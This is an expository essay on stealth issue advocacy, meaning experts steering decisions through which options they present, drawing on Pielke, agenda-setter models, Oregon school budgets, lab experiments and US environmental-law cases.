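# Stealth issue advocacy through the options that experts present

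## What stealth issue advocacy is

Stealth issue advocacy is advancing a preferred policy while claiming only to report the science or the facts. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, made the term well known with *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book on scientists' role in policy and politics. In *When Scientists Politicize Science*, Pielke (2006) credited the phrase to Robert Lackey, a fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Lackey (2004) had complained in *Normative Science* of "stealth policy advocacy" in his own field, by which he meant scientific information with an unstated policy preference built into it.

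Stealth issue advocacy often takes the form of a dispute over evidence. In *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book, Adler (2007) describes climate change advocates who exaggerate how certain the science is and others who exaggerate the doubts. But an adviser can also do this without disputing any facts. An adviser (an expert, an expert body or an AI system) tells a decision maker (a minister, a council, a voter or someone who puts a question to an AI system) what the options are, and the decision maker chooses among them. The adviser can steer that choice just by deciding which options to list, how to word the question and which option to put first, even if every statement in the advice is true.

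### Four open roles and a hidden one

In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the online edition of the book's first chapter, Pielke (2012) asks the reader to imagine a visitor who wants somewhere to eat dinner. The reader, who lives in the town and so counts as the expert, can help in four ways.

A pure scientist has no interest in the visitor's decision and hands over the US government's dietary guidelines. A science arbiter waits for factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is, and answers them without telling the visitor what to want. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023), a philosopher's survey of the subject, compares this adviser to a human search engine. An issue advocate tries to get the visitor into one restaurant or, in a milder case, one category of restaurant, such as Thai. An honest broker supplies information on all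 the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor.

Issue advocates and honest brokers both engage with the decision itself, and what separates them is the direction in which they push the range of choice. Issue advocates try to reduce it, often to a single outcome. Honest brokers try to widen it, or at least to make it clear, so that decision makers can do the reducing themselves according to their own values. Pielke's everyday example of an honest broker is a travel website such as Expedia, which lists the flights and hotels of many companies, where an airline's own site lists only its own. He adds, in Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*|

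According to an online series about the book, committees usually broker better than individuals do, because any one person has biases and rarely knows everything relevant to a policy.

Pielke also describes a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who hides advocacy by posing as a pure scientist or science arbiter. The Working Waterfront reported a talk in which he told the restaurant story. In that version, a local sends him to McDonald's, and he wonders whether the local owns shares in the company or has a nephew on the staff. A local with such a nephew would be a stealth issue advocate if they gave him a sheet headed "Places to eat in town" that listed McDonald's and two restaurants that closed last year.

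Pielke objects to advocacy only when it is concealed. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book, Pielke (2007) calls the issue advocate's role a noble one in any democracy. His clearest example of concealment comes from an interview that the Free Mind Podcast published as *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript*. People often claim that, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the world has to halve its emissions by 2030. They leave out the condition that emissions have to fall by that much if governments want a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. Governments negotiated the 1.5-degree target, and it did not come from a measurement. The interviewer then described a scientist who states the condition, says that missing the target worries her personally, and calls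 for an end to oil. Pielke found that perfectly acceptable.

### Tornadoes, abortion and the linear model

Pielke argues that the role that suits an adviser depends on how far people agree about values and how much they know. He illustrates this with a thought experiment, which Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, retells in her review of the book in American Scientist (2008). Some fifty people are in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and they must decide whether to go down to the basement. Everyone wants to live, so the only open questions are factual: where the tornado is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. If the same people had to decide whether their community should permit abortion, more information would not bring the two sides together.

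In *Values*, the chapter that contains the experiment, Pielke (2007) calls these "Tornado Politics" and "Abortion Politics". Values matter in the tornado case too, but they go unnoticed because nobody disputes them. A pure scientist or a science arbiter can give the people in that room all the help they need. According to Roussos's summary of the book, Pielke wants issue advocates and honest brokers where values clash and uncertainty is high. He thinks honest brokers are useful when politics is gridlocked or when only specialists could know what the options are, but add little when rival campaign groups together already cover the whole range of options.

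Pielke uses the same reasoning to judge where scientists do damage by taking sides. He thinks they do little in the abortion debate, because the options are plain and the sides have formed. He contrasts this with the debate over the ozone layer. While some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that deplete it, others worked on substitutes, which helped persuade industry to accept regulation. Pielke suggests that if those scientists had joined the argument instead, it might have lasted much longer. He is guessing about what would have happened, but the example does show that experts can create new options, which campaigners usually cannot.

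Advisers make a mistake when they treat a conflict of values as tornado politics, in which information can settle the choice. The economist David Pannell's short summary of the distinction, *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), gives climate change as the obvious example. The mistake rests on what Pielke calls the linear model, the belief that once the science is right, the policy will follow. Adler quotes two versions from the book: a weaker one, in which agreement on the science is a precondition for political agreement, and a stronger one, in which the facts compel a particular policy.

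Pielke's evidence against both forms of the linear model comes from the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems are less severe than campaigners claim. As Pielke reads the dispute, Lomborg and his scientific critics disagreed about the facts on forests but agreed on which policies made sense, so agreement on policy did not require agreement on the science. On climate, they largely agreed on the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on cutting emissions, so the science did not dictate a policy. These two cases are enough to refute a claim about what must always happen, but they don't show how often the linear model works tolerably well. Jasanoff thinks Pielke draws too firm a line between disputes over values and decisions that information can settle, such as whether to shelter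 from a tornado, because new knowledge can move an issue from the first kind towards the second.

Lawmakers, as well as scientists, keep the linear model alive by writing it into statutes, and Adler faults Pielke for overlooking them. Under the US Clean Air Act, as Adler read it in 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency must regulate a pollutant once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health, even if the act provides only clumsy tools for doing so. Interest groups therefore have a strong reason to fight over the finding, because it commits the agency to regulate.

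### The power to define the alternatives

If facts do not determine a policy, someone has to choose it from a set of options, and whoever draws up that set influences the choice. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He was writing about parties and pressure groups. He observed that debating teams accept the motion in advance, whereas political opponents fight over what the motion is, because the side that settles it has gained much of what it wanted. *E. E. Schattschneider*, an overview of the book, credits it with developing the concept of agenda-setting, the struggle over which issues are considered at all.

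Schattschneider's word "supreme" is too strong to prove, since a minister can send a list of options back and a voter can ignore it. Pielke still drew on Schattschneider's view of democracy to define the four roles, which differ along two axes. The first is the adviser's view of science, which is either the linear model or a "stakeholder" model, in which the people who will use the knowledge have a say in how scientists produce it. The second is the adviser's view of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, the fourth US president, interest groups compete and experts lend their knowledge to one group or another. In the view he names after Schattschneider, the public chooses among alternatives that experts help to make clear.

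| View of democracy | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| Madison: groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: the public chooses among clear alternatives | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Advisers hold this power partly because decision makers often cannot list the options themselves. Roussos works through a simplified case, replacing the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from floods. He sets out the decision as a table, with policy options as rows and possible rises in sea level as columns. Suppose that the present gates remain safe up to a rise of 30 centimetres, one new design copes with up to 70, and a more expensive design copes with more. An official who does not know that 70 centimetres is a threshold cannot know that there are two new barriers to choose between. Scientists therefore supply the options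 in the rows as well as the probabilities of the columns. According to Roussos, philosophers who ask whether science can be free of values have looked mostly at how scientists weigh evidence and estimate probabilities, and much less at the options they supply.

### Two conditions, and the question of intent

An option list serves stealth issue advocacy when the adviser, or whoever shaped the advice, has narrowed it towards a preferred outcome and the adviser claims not to be advocating. An adviser who narrows the list but admits to a preference is an ordinary issue advocate. Cutting forty options to five and giving the reasons is shortlisting, which any busy decision maker will want. An adviser can also advocate without narrowing the list. Garrard et al. (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, agree with Pielke that scientists should widen the range of options, and argue that they can do so while openly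 stating their own position.

Checking each condition separately shows that some of Pielke's own examples are weaker than he makes them sound. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, Pielke (2010) criticises Jane Lubchenco, then head of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who had told reporters that her agency's role was to inform people, not to convince them of anything. Pielke replied that she obviously wanted to convince them, since she had just complained of an organised effort to confuse the public. She may have wanted to, but the remarks he quotes are about whether the climate is changing and don't mention any policy she could have favoured. She disclaimed advocacy, but nothing in the quotation narrows anyone's choice.

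The case of the Hubble Space Telescope is a closer fit. In 2004 a US National Research Council panel recommended using the space shuttle to extend the telescope's life. Pielke wrote in 2006 that many of the panel's members had a professional interest in that outcome, and he asked whether the panel had considered other options and why it had rejected them. Those are the right questions to ask about a list of options, but he did not answer them, so stealth advocacy remains only a suspicion in this case.

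Pielke's definitions usually imply that the adviser intends the advocacy. In 2010 he wrote of scientists who claim to focus on science but "are really seeking to advance a political agenda", and in the online series he describes an expert who seeks to hide their advocacy. But Roussos quotes a passage of *The Honest Broker* in which even a good-faith attempt to stick to the science turns into politics, and the expert "may not even be aware" of it. Jasanoff also reads Pielke as including people who do not admit their advocacy to themselves.

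Lackey is the least interested in motive. He objects to biologists who call a change in a river "degradation" or "improvement", because such words assume that one state of the river is the right one. He calls this "subtle, perhaps unintentional, but still policy advocacy." The preference is built into the profession's vocabulary, and a young biologist can pick it up without choosing it.

The disagreement over intent matters less than it seems to, because the two sides use "stealth" for different purposes. The word ought to require intent when it is an accusation, since it is unfair to level it at someone who made an honest mistake. It need not when it describes the effect on the decision maker, because a council can't choose an option it never hears of, whatever the reason for the omission. Motives are also hard to establish in a committee of thirty, and harder still in an AI system, whereas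 anyone can compare a list with the options that exist and read what the adviser claimed about it. If intent isn't required, though, "towards" has to distinguish a slanted list from one that is merely incomplete because options are missing at random. A list is slanted towards an outcome if it regularly leaves out that outcome's strongest rivals, even if nobody planned it.

### Four policies for a town that floods

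In an invented example, a coastal town floods more often than it used to, and its council has four policies to choose from: build a sea wall, buy out the homes at risk, raise the houses on higher foundations, or spend nothing new. An adviser scores each policy from 0 to 10 on three criteria. A 10 is always the best score, so a 10 for low cost means the cheapest policy.

| Policy | Safety | Low cost | Keeping residents in place |
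|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Buying out homes | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Raising houses | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| No new spending | 1 | 10 | 7 |

No policy in the table beats another on all three criteria. Buying out homes is the safest option but the worst at keeping residents in place. The sea wall keeps the most residents in place but costs the most. Raising houses is neither best nor worst on any criterion. The council therefore cannot choose a policy from the scores alone, even if everyone in town accepts all of them.

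To turn the scores into a ranking, somebody has to give each criterion a weight, a number that expresses how much it counts. If safety has a weight of 3 and low cost a weight of 1, one extra point of safety is worth as much as three extra points of low cost. Multiplying each of a policy's scores by the criterion's weight and adding the results gives the policy's total, and the totals determine the ranking.

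An engineer who knows the tides and the ground can defend the sea wall's score of 9 for safety, so that part of the table resembles the tornado example. But no study of the tides can establish how many points of safety a family's wish to stay in its house is worth, and neighbours who agree on all twelve scores may still disagree bitterly about that. An adviser who gives the council a finished ranking has already chosen the weights on the council's behalf, whether or not the report states them.

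## Leaving options off the list

An adviser who draws up the list of policies can settle the result by leaving some off, even if the council sets its own weights. The council picks whichever listed policy scores best by those weights.

### Which options have to go

Suppose the flooded town's council cares most about safety and gives it a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 each for low cost and keeping residents in place. The sea wall's total is then 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4. The adviser gives each of the three criteria a weight of one third and would like the town to raise its houses.

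| Policy | Total by the council's weights | Total by the adviser's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Buying out homes | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Raising houses | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| No new spending | 4.0 | 6.0 |

If the council sees all four policies, it builds the wall. If the adviser leaves out only the wall, the council buys out homes, which the adviser likes least, so the adviser would have done better to show all four. To get the houses raised, the adviser has to leave out the buyouts as well. The council then compares raising houses, at 6.4, with no new spending, at 4.0, and the decision looks easy.

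The adviser therefore has to remove every policy that the council ranks above the adviser's favourite, and can leave the others on the list. This requires knowing the council's ranking, and a small mistake can lead the council to choose a different policy. Suppose the adviser wants to raise houses and believes that the council gives safety a weight of 0.5 and splits the rest equally. The wall then scores 7.0, raising houses 6.5 and buyouts 6.25, so dropping only the wall seems to be enough. But if the true weight is 0.6, the council chooses the buyouts. The switch comes at a safety weight of about 0.53.

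An adviser who is unsure of the council's weights can drop both rivals to be safe, but each extra omission is another policy that a councillor might remember from somewhere else. Dropping both also hurts the council more than it helps the adviser, because raising houses is a full point worse than the wall by the council's weights and only a third of a point better by the adviser's.

### One proposal against the status quo

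The shortest list that still offers a choice has one proposal and the option of leaving things as they are. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power such a list gives the person who writes it. They had in mind local budgets, where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a sum and the voters accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, the law determines the outcome, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all.

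Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that he wants the largest budget he can get. But they write that a superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

The model is easiest to follow with a single decision maker who dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. Let *m* be the decision maker's ideal sum, *q* the status quo and *s* the setter's ideal, where *q* < *m* < *s*. The status quo falls short of the decision maker's ideal by *m* − *q*, so the decision maker will accept any increase that overshoots that ideal by no more than the same amount. The highest acceptable sum is therefore *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. The setter proposes the lower of *s* and that sum, or min(*s*, 2*m* − *q*).

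If the status quo is 10, the decision maker's ideal is 40 and the setter's is 80, the setter proposes 70. Because 70 is as far above 40 as 10 is below it, the decision maker is indifferent between the two, and accepts on Romer and Rosenthal's assumption that indifferent people vote yes. (A cautious setter would propose 69.) The decision maker is then no better off than before the vote.

| Status quo | Setter's best proposal | Distance from the decision maker's ideal of 40 |
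|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 0 | 80 | 40 |

A worse status quo gives the setter more power. Each unit cut from the status quo adds a unit to the budget that the setter can get approved, until the setter reaches his own ideal. Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version for many voters, without assuming that overspending and underspending are equally bad. If each voter has one favourite budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction, lowering a status quo that is already below the median voter's favourite never lowers the budget that passes.

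If anyone could make a proposal, someone would propose 40, and it would beat 70. The setter's power comes entirely from the sums between 10 and 70 that nobody else may put on the ballot. (Where a decision takes several votes, a setter may also control their order.)

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve spending on a new one. Standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition, provided that a new bridge is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one that they all think is too expensive.

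In the model, most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without their approval, because they then have a tolerable budget to fall back on when they vote no. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that zero-base budgeting, in which an agency has to justify its whole budget from scratch, could strengthen agencies whose work nobody is willing to lose. A legislature that might have cut such an agency's budget by a tenth cannot credibly threaten to eliminate it.

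The same logic applies to a minister who hears "this plan or nothing" in the week after a flood, though two differences weaken the comparison. The voters in the model know that other budgets are possible but can't vote for them, whereas a minister may not know the alternatives. On the other hand, a superintendent has a legal monopoly over the ballot, while a minister can usually consult someone else. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller point out that William Niskanen's earlier model of government bureaus, on which Romer and Rosenthal drew, assumes a passive legislature. An adviser should have less power over a decision maker who argues back.

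### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model. A school district there could levy a sum based on its 1916 spending, plus 6 percent a year, without a vote. Anything above that needed the voters' approval. Because of what they had spent half a century earlier, some districts had a comfortable budget to fall back on and others had nothing. If proposals competed freely, this difference should not affect what districts spent.

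The threat of closure did affect what superintendents proposed. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied the 1971 votes in 111 districts and estimated that a district needed about $211 a pupil to keep its schools open. Superintendents whose fallback was just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than those whose fallback was just above it. The threat was real, since some Oregon schools had closed for months after voters turned down the budget.

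The fit is far from perfect. Above the threshold, a higher fallback went with slightly higher proposals, though the simple formula predicts lower ones. Romer and Rosenthal had already argued that the direction becomes unclear when a superintendent can't predict who will vote. Superintendents plainly couldn't predict it very well, since voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts, although every district eventually passed a budget. The superintendents also did not seem to learn much from losing. Sixteen of the 42 resubmitted the same budget, and three asked for slightly more.

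Oregon gave each school district a grant averaging about $229 per pupil, whether or not voters passed the local budget. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked 97 percent of this money, with a standard error of 20 points. Had voters counted it, they would have seen that almost every district could keep its schools open without a yes vote. Superintendents therefore benefited from voters' ignorance, though they may have done nothing to create it.

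A later change in Oregon law allowed a sharper test of the theory. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district that lost its vote spend at least as much as it had the year before. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the two regimes and found that the safety net sharply limited superintendents' ability to use a bad fallback as a threat, as the formula predicts when *q* rises.

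Romer and Rosenthal were testing their own theory in both studies, so other researchers' work matters too. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that spending depended on the characteristics of the median voter, but also on the decisions of school boards and administrators. Romer and Rosenthal found limits to their theory themselves when they studied 544 school districts in New York State with Munley (1992), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. One plausible reason is that people in a small district know the superintendent and can ask what else is possible.

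### How an organisation filters options

Most decision makers get their options from an organisation, where many people can drop one before it reaches the top, and some do so on purpose. Summing up earlier empirical work in *Stacking the Deck*, Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1987) write that officials with a strong sense of mission design the alternatives to make their superior more likely to choose the kind of programme they want.

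But an organisation can filter options even if nobody in it is scheming. The political scientist Thomas Hammond linked agenda control to organisational structure in a 1986 article, *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics*. To see how this can happen, suppose the flooded town has two departments, each of which may send the council only one policy, and both department heads weigh safety, cost and residents equally, as the adviser does.

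In one version of the town hall, a works department handles the wall and raising houses, and a finance department handles buyouts and the option of no new spending. Each department sends the council only its higher-scoring option. The works department proposes raising houses, which it scores at 6.7 against 6.3 for the wall. The finance department proposes no new spending, which it scores at 6.0 against 5.0 for buyouts. The council receives the same list that a scheming adviser would have written, and it chooses to raise the houses.

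Two departments could divide the work by place. The coast department chooses between a wall and no new spending, and the housing department chooses between raising houses and buying them out. The coast department recommends the wall to the council, the housing department recommends raising houses, and the council builds the wall.

The two versions differ only in the organisation chart. The officials, their opinions and the four policies are the same, and everyone has recommended what he or she honestly thinks best. To find the cause, the council would have to ask each department which options it rejected. It would not find the cause by looking for a biased official, and it would learn little from asking either department head about motives.

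Bendor and colleagues add that superiors may anticipate the manipulation and counter it. In one of their models, the superior rejects poor proposals and considers options from other policy specialists. In another, the superior sets incentives in advance that give the official less reason to search selectively. The first remedy would also help the council in the town hall, since a rival specialist might propose the wall that was left off the list. Incentives would not help there, because neither official is searching selectively on purpose.

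### Five advisers and a leader who can only say no

In a laboratory at Indiana University, Haney, Herzberg and Wilson (1992), in *Advice and Consent*, tested how much the power to reject options helps a leader whose organisation filters them. Each group had five advisers and one leader, who communicated only through computers and didn't know who was who. A policy was a point on a square map about 300 units wide. Every participant had an ideal point on the map and earned more money the closer the final policy came to it.

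Any adviser could propose a new policy, and if another adviser seconded it, the advisers voted on whether to replace the current policy with it. A proposal that won went to the leader, who could accept or veto it. The leader could not propose anything but decided when to stop. The experimenters also gave the leader a different preferred policy from most of the advisers.

They varied where the advisers' ideal points lay and whether a proposal needed three or four of the five advisers' votes. In half of the trials the ideal points were spread around the map, so that for every policy there was another that a majority preferred. In the other half, one adviser's ideal point could beat every alternative in a majority vote. Each of the four combinations had eight trials.

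When the advisers were spread out and three votes were enough, leaders vetoed 60 of the 90 proposals that reached them, which helped move the final policies in the leader's direction. But leaders seldom got what they wanted, because they had to wait for the advisers to suggest it. In one trial the leader cast eight vetoes, seven of them against the same proposal, which the advisers kept bringing back.

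Leaders did worse when more advisers had to agree. When the advisers' ideal points were spread out, the final policy was on average about 125 units from the leader's ideal under the three-vote rule and about 182 units under the four-vote rule, based on the coordinates listed in the article. At those distances, the payment formula gives a leader roughly $4.90 and $2.35, out of a possible $25. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), though it rests on sixteen trials. When one adviser's ideal point could beat every alternative, the voting rule made no significant difference.

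This finding qualifies the idea, supported by the online series about Pielke's book, that committees make better honest brokers than individuals. A committee may have fewer blind spots than one person, but if it reports only what nearly all its members accept, it drops whatever a minority dislikes. Under the four-vote rule, with one dominant adviser, only six of the advisers' 307 proposals could have won enough votes to go forward.

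One trial is close to a pure case of agenda control. The leader had accepted a policy that suited one adviser well. That adviser was then quicker than the others to call votes, and called them on 39 of the next 41 proposals. All 39 would have suited that adviser even better, and none passed. The group had already made 55 proposals that could have replaced the current policy, but only one came to a vote, and it failed. The leader gave up after 23 minutes.

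Haney and colleagues warn that real leaders usually choose advisers who think as they do, which would make such conflicts rarer. But the experiment probably understates what an adviser can do through stealth advocacy. The leader knew that the whole map existed and could see that the proposals were far from the ideal point, whereas a decision maker who has never heard of the sea wall can't tell that it is missing from the list. The advisers also had no reason to pretend to be neutral, so the experiment tests the power to control options but not the effect of appearing neutral while doing so.

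### Whether silence gives the adviser away

Some economists would expect omission to fail, because a sensible decision maker should be suspicious of what the adviser leaves out. The usual example is a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, every seller with a better one will speak up. Only sellers with below-average products then stay silent, so buyers lower their guess. That gives those with the better products in this group a reason to speak too, and the process continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling.

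The same argument applies to a list of options. Suppose the councillors know that the town could build a gate across the harbour mouth and that the adviser has studied it. They also know that the adviser wants to raise the houses, an option that scores 6.4 by the council's weights. If the gate scored less than 6.4, listing it would not hurt the adviser's case. So if the adviser leaves the gate off the list, it probably scores more than 6.4, and the councillors should ask to see that option.

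Councillors can infer less from a missing policy if the adviser also omits some for innocent reasons. Suppose that 50 of 100 possible policies are better than raising houses, and that the adviser hides all of those but also drops 25 of the weaker ones to keep the report short. A missing policy then has a two-in-three chance of being better than raising houses. The councillors still have a good reason to ask about it, but they can no longer be sure that it is better, and the adviser can say that it was left out for brevity.

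The larger problem is that unravelling requires the councillors to know that harbour gates exist. If they don't, they can't wonder why the report doesn't mention one. The official in Roussos's Thames Barrier example is in the same position. Unravelling also requires the decision maker to know which way the adviser leans, which stealth issue advocacy hides. A buyer knows that the seller wants to sell, but a council that believes its adviser has no preference will assume that a short list is complete or was shortened honestly.

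Oregon's voters provide some evidence on whether people work out for themselves what experts leave out. Voters didn't need specialist knowledge to think of the state grant, and they had money at stake, yet their districts' budgets look as if they ignored almost all of the grant. The evidence is indirect, because Ladha and colleagues inferred what voters believed from the budgets that superintendents proposed and did not ask any voters. It also doesn't show how voters would have reacted if they had noticed that a superintendent was avoiding the subject. But it does suggest that decision makers' ability to work out missing facts protects them only weakly, even when those facts are available to them.

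People can suspect that an option is missing even if they can't name it. They can ask the adviser what else he or she considered and why it isn't on the list, as Pielke wanted to ask the Hubble panel. An adviser who left out the sea wall to get the houses raised must then either mention the wall or lie about it. The question works less well on the two department heads, because each will give an honest account of a rejected policy only if the council thinks to ask both of them. It also fails if the council's own instructions ruled out the wall, for example by asking only for ways to protect individual houses, because the adviser can then truthfully reply that the wall wasn't what the council asked for.

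## Defining the question so that only some options qualify

Other things besides the wording of a request can remove options before an adviser starts work. Advisers may belong to a committee or profession that deals with only part of the problem, or they may not study a policy because they expect politicians or the public to reject it. Their report on the remaining options can still be honest.

### A purpose works as a filter

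Suppose the flooded town's adviser begins the study by writing that its purpose is "to find an affordable way of keeping residents in their homes". Few councillors would object to that. But if "affordable" requires a score of at least 5 for low cost, and "keeping residents in their homes" requires at least 8 for keeping residents in place, three of the four policies fail. The sea wall costs too much, buying out homes fails both tests, and the policy of no new spending scores only 7 for keeping residents in place. Only raising the houses qualifies, although the council's own weights favour the wall.

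When the council adds up weighted scores, the wall's 9 for safety can make up for its 1 for low cost. A purpose sets a minimum, and an option that misses it is ruled out however safe it is. To rank raising houses first through the weights alone, the adviser would have to persuade the council to nearly double the weight on low cost, from 0.2 to about 0.39, while still counting safety three times as heavily as keeping residents in place. Councillors would probably notice that change, but they are less likely to notice the word "affordable" in the purpose.

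An adviser could choose that word deliberately because they want the houses raised, or could have no preference and use it without thinking. Setting limits in advance can be sensible, since a council that can't pay for a wall should say so before anyone studies one. The danger is that someone else sets the limit, or that the council agrees to it without realising which options it rules out.

### Purpose and need in American law

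US environmental law has the best-documented cases, because agencies must publish their reasoning and citizens can sue over it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency that plans a major action with significant effects on the environment must prepare an environmental impact statement, which compares the action with its alternatives. The act does not tell the agency which one to choose. In the 1990s, the regulations under the act required the agency to state the project's "purpose and need" and to study all reasonable alternatives and the option of taking no action.

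An alternative is reasonable only if it meets the project's purpose, so whoever writes the purpose largely decides which alternatives are considered. Federal highway officials wrote in the *Environmental Review Toolkit*, an online guide for road planners, that purpose and need "drives the process for alternatives consideration". They also told planners to argue in the statement of purpose and need that the project's importance justified its environmental damage. The same statement therefore set the terms for comparing the alternatives and argued for the project.

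### A cargo hub in Toledo

Agencies often have to rule on projects proposed by applicants who already know which option they want. Burlington Air Express, a freight airline based in Fort Wayne, Indiana, looked at seventeen sites in four states and chose the Toledo Express Airport in Ohio. The local port authority hoped for a thousand jobs and asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an expansion of the airport, which lies half a mile from a park with a rare oak savanna. In its impact statement, the FAA briefly described five alternatives, including other airports, but studied only two in depth: approving the plan and doing nothing. Nearby residents sued.

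They lost on this point, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991). Judge Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an action's goals determine which alternatives are reasonable. He gave the example of a utility that wants to build a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. A reactor in northern New York might do just as well if the goal is to supply New England with energy, but not if the goal is also to create jobs in Vernon. The FAA had defined its goal as launching a cargo hub in Toledo and helping the city's economy, so no airport elsewhere could qualify.

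Thomas wrote that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one alternative would achieve them, because that would make the statement "a foreordained formality". Yet he also described the Toledo plan as the only proposal that might reasonably achieve the FAA's goal. He accepted that goal because Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had left airlines free to decide where to put them, and because he thought an agency should take an applicant's needs into account.

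In his dissent, Judge James Buckley argued that the FAA had simply taken Burlington's word that it had no alternative to Toledo. The airline's consultants had recommended Toledo but never claimed it was the only feasible site. Burlington admitted that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne, which had failed to put together enough money. In April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority wrote that it could expect to arrange a package similar to Toledo's, and Burlington replied that it would turn to Fort Wayne if the Toledo plan ran into trouble. In late June Burlington's chief executive told the FAA that the airline had no "existing viable alternative", and the agency let the statement stand. Buckley said that neither the public nor the FAA could know whether Fort Wayne was the better site.

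The remaining options were one proposal and the status quo, the same form of choice that Oregon's superintendents gave their voters. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a worse status quo lets the agenda setter get more approved, and Buckley thought the FAA had made the status quo look worse than it was. The FAA counted the 750 jobs and $17 million that Toledo would forgo in the first full year without the project, but ignored the jobs that Fort Wayne would keep. Burlington's payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo, so Fort Wayne would lose most of the wages that Toledo gained.

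The port authority had also picked the consultants who drafted the impact statement, although the regulations required the FAA to choose them and required them to declare any interest in the outcome. The court ordered the FAA to obtain the missing declaration but let the statement stand. In the Environmental Law Reporter, the lawyer Peter Kirsch and the law student Conrad Rippy (1991) wrote that the opinion appeared on its surface to conflict with the regulations, and they proposed a reading that would reconcile the two.

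### A reservoir for Marion

Six years later another appeals court agreed with Buckley. Marion, a city in southern Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek and sell some of the water to a neighbouring rural water district. It needed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which assumed that the purpose was to supply both users from a single source and therefore studied only single sources. Opponents pointed out that Marion could connect its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from Rend Lake. The pipeline was seven miles away, five miles closer than Sugar Creek.

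In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Seventh Circuit set out three questions that an agency must answer in order: what the purpose is, which alternatives are reasonable given that purpose, and how thoroughly to study each one. It held that the Corps had gone wrong on the first. Marion and the water district were both short of water, and the Corps had concluded that they needed the same solution. The court thought that a single source for both was "maybe, even probably" right, but the Corps had never checked.

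The Seventh Circuit openly disagreed with the D.C. Circuit and quoted Buckley on the need for scepticism towards "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary". The case also shows how little a court needs to know about motive. The Corps had never written down the single-source purpose, so a district judge had to infer it from what the Corps had done. An earlier judge had criticised the Corps for the same assumption five years before the appeal. The Seventh Circuit still presumed that the failure was "inadvertent", but it ruled against the Corps.

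### How general should a purpose be?

In all three cases, the town's included, a more general purpose brings options back.

| Case | Narrow purpose | More general purpose | Options that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded town | Find an affordable way of keeping residents in their homes | Reduce harm from floods | Sea wall, buying out homes |
| Toledo | Launch a cargo hub in Toledo and help its economy | Give Burlington a permanent hub | Fort Wayne's airport |
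| Marion | Supply two users from one source | Supply both users with more water | A separate source for each |

Thomas objected to this. The Toledo residents said that the FAA should have considered the project's "general goal", and he asked how anyone could tell a general goal from a specific one, and who should do it. A purpose can always be made more general. Burlington wanted a hub to move freight, but people could also move freight by road or send less of it. At some point the list of options becomes useless, and Thomas thought that the law let the agency decide where to stop, within reason.

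He was right that no level of generality is the correct one. But the Seventh Circuit didn't need a correct level, because it only asked whether anyone had tested the restriction that removed the other options. That test is easier to apply when the restriction describes a means. Marion wanted water, and a single lake was only a way to get it, so the Corps could have checked whether it was the best way. Toledo wanted jobs in Toledo as an end, and no study could show that end to be mistaken. Buckley replied that the FAA works for the nation, and that jobs in Toledo were the city's end and not the nation's.

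An applicant's purpose can also exclude quite different kinds of options. In another airport case (judgment on Justia), the FAA decided that neither a new airport elsewhere nor a high-speed railway would serve the purposes of a proposed expansion. It then studied in detail two ways of expanding the airport and the option of taking no action.

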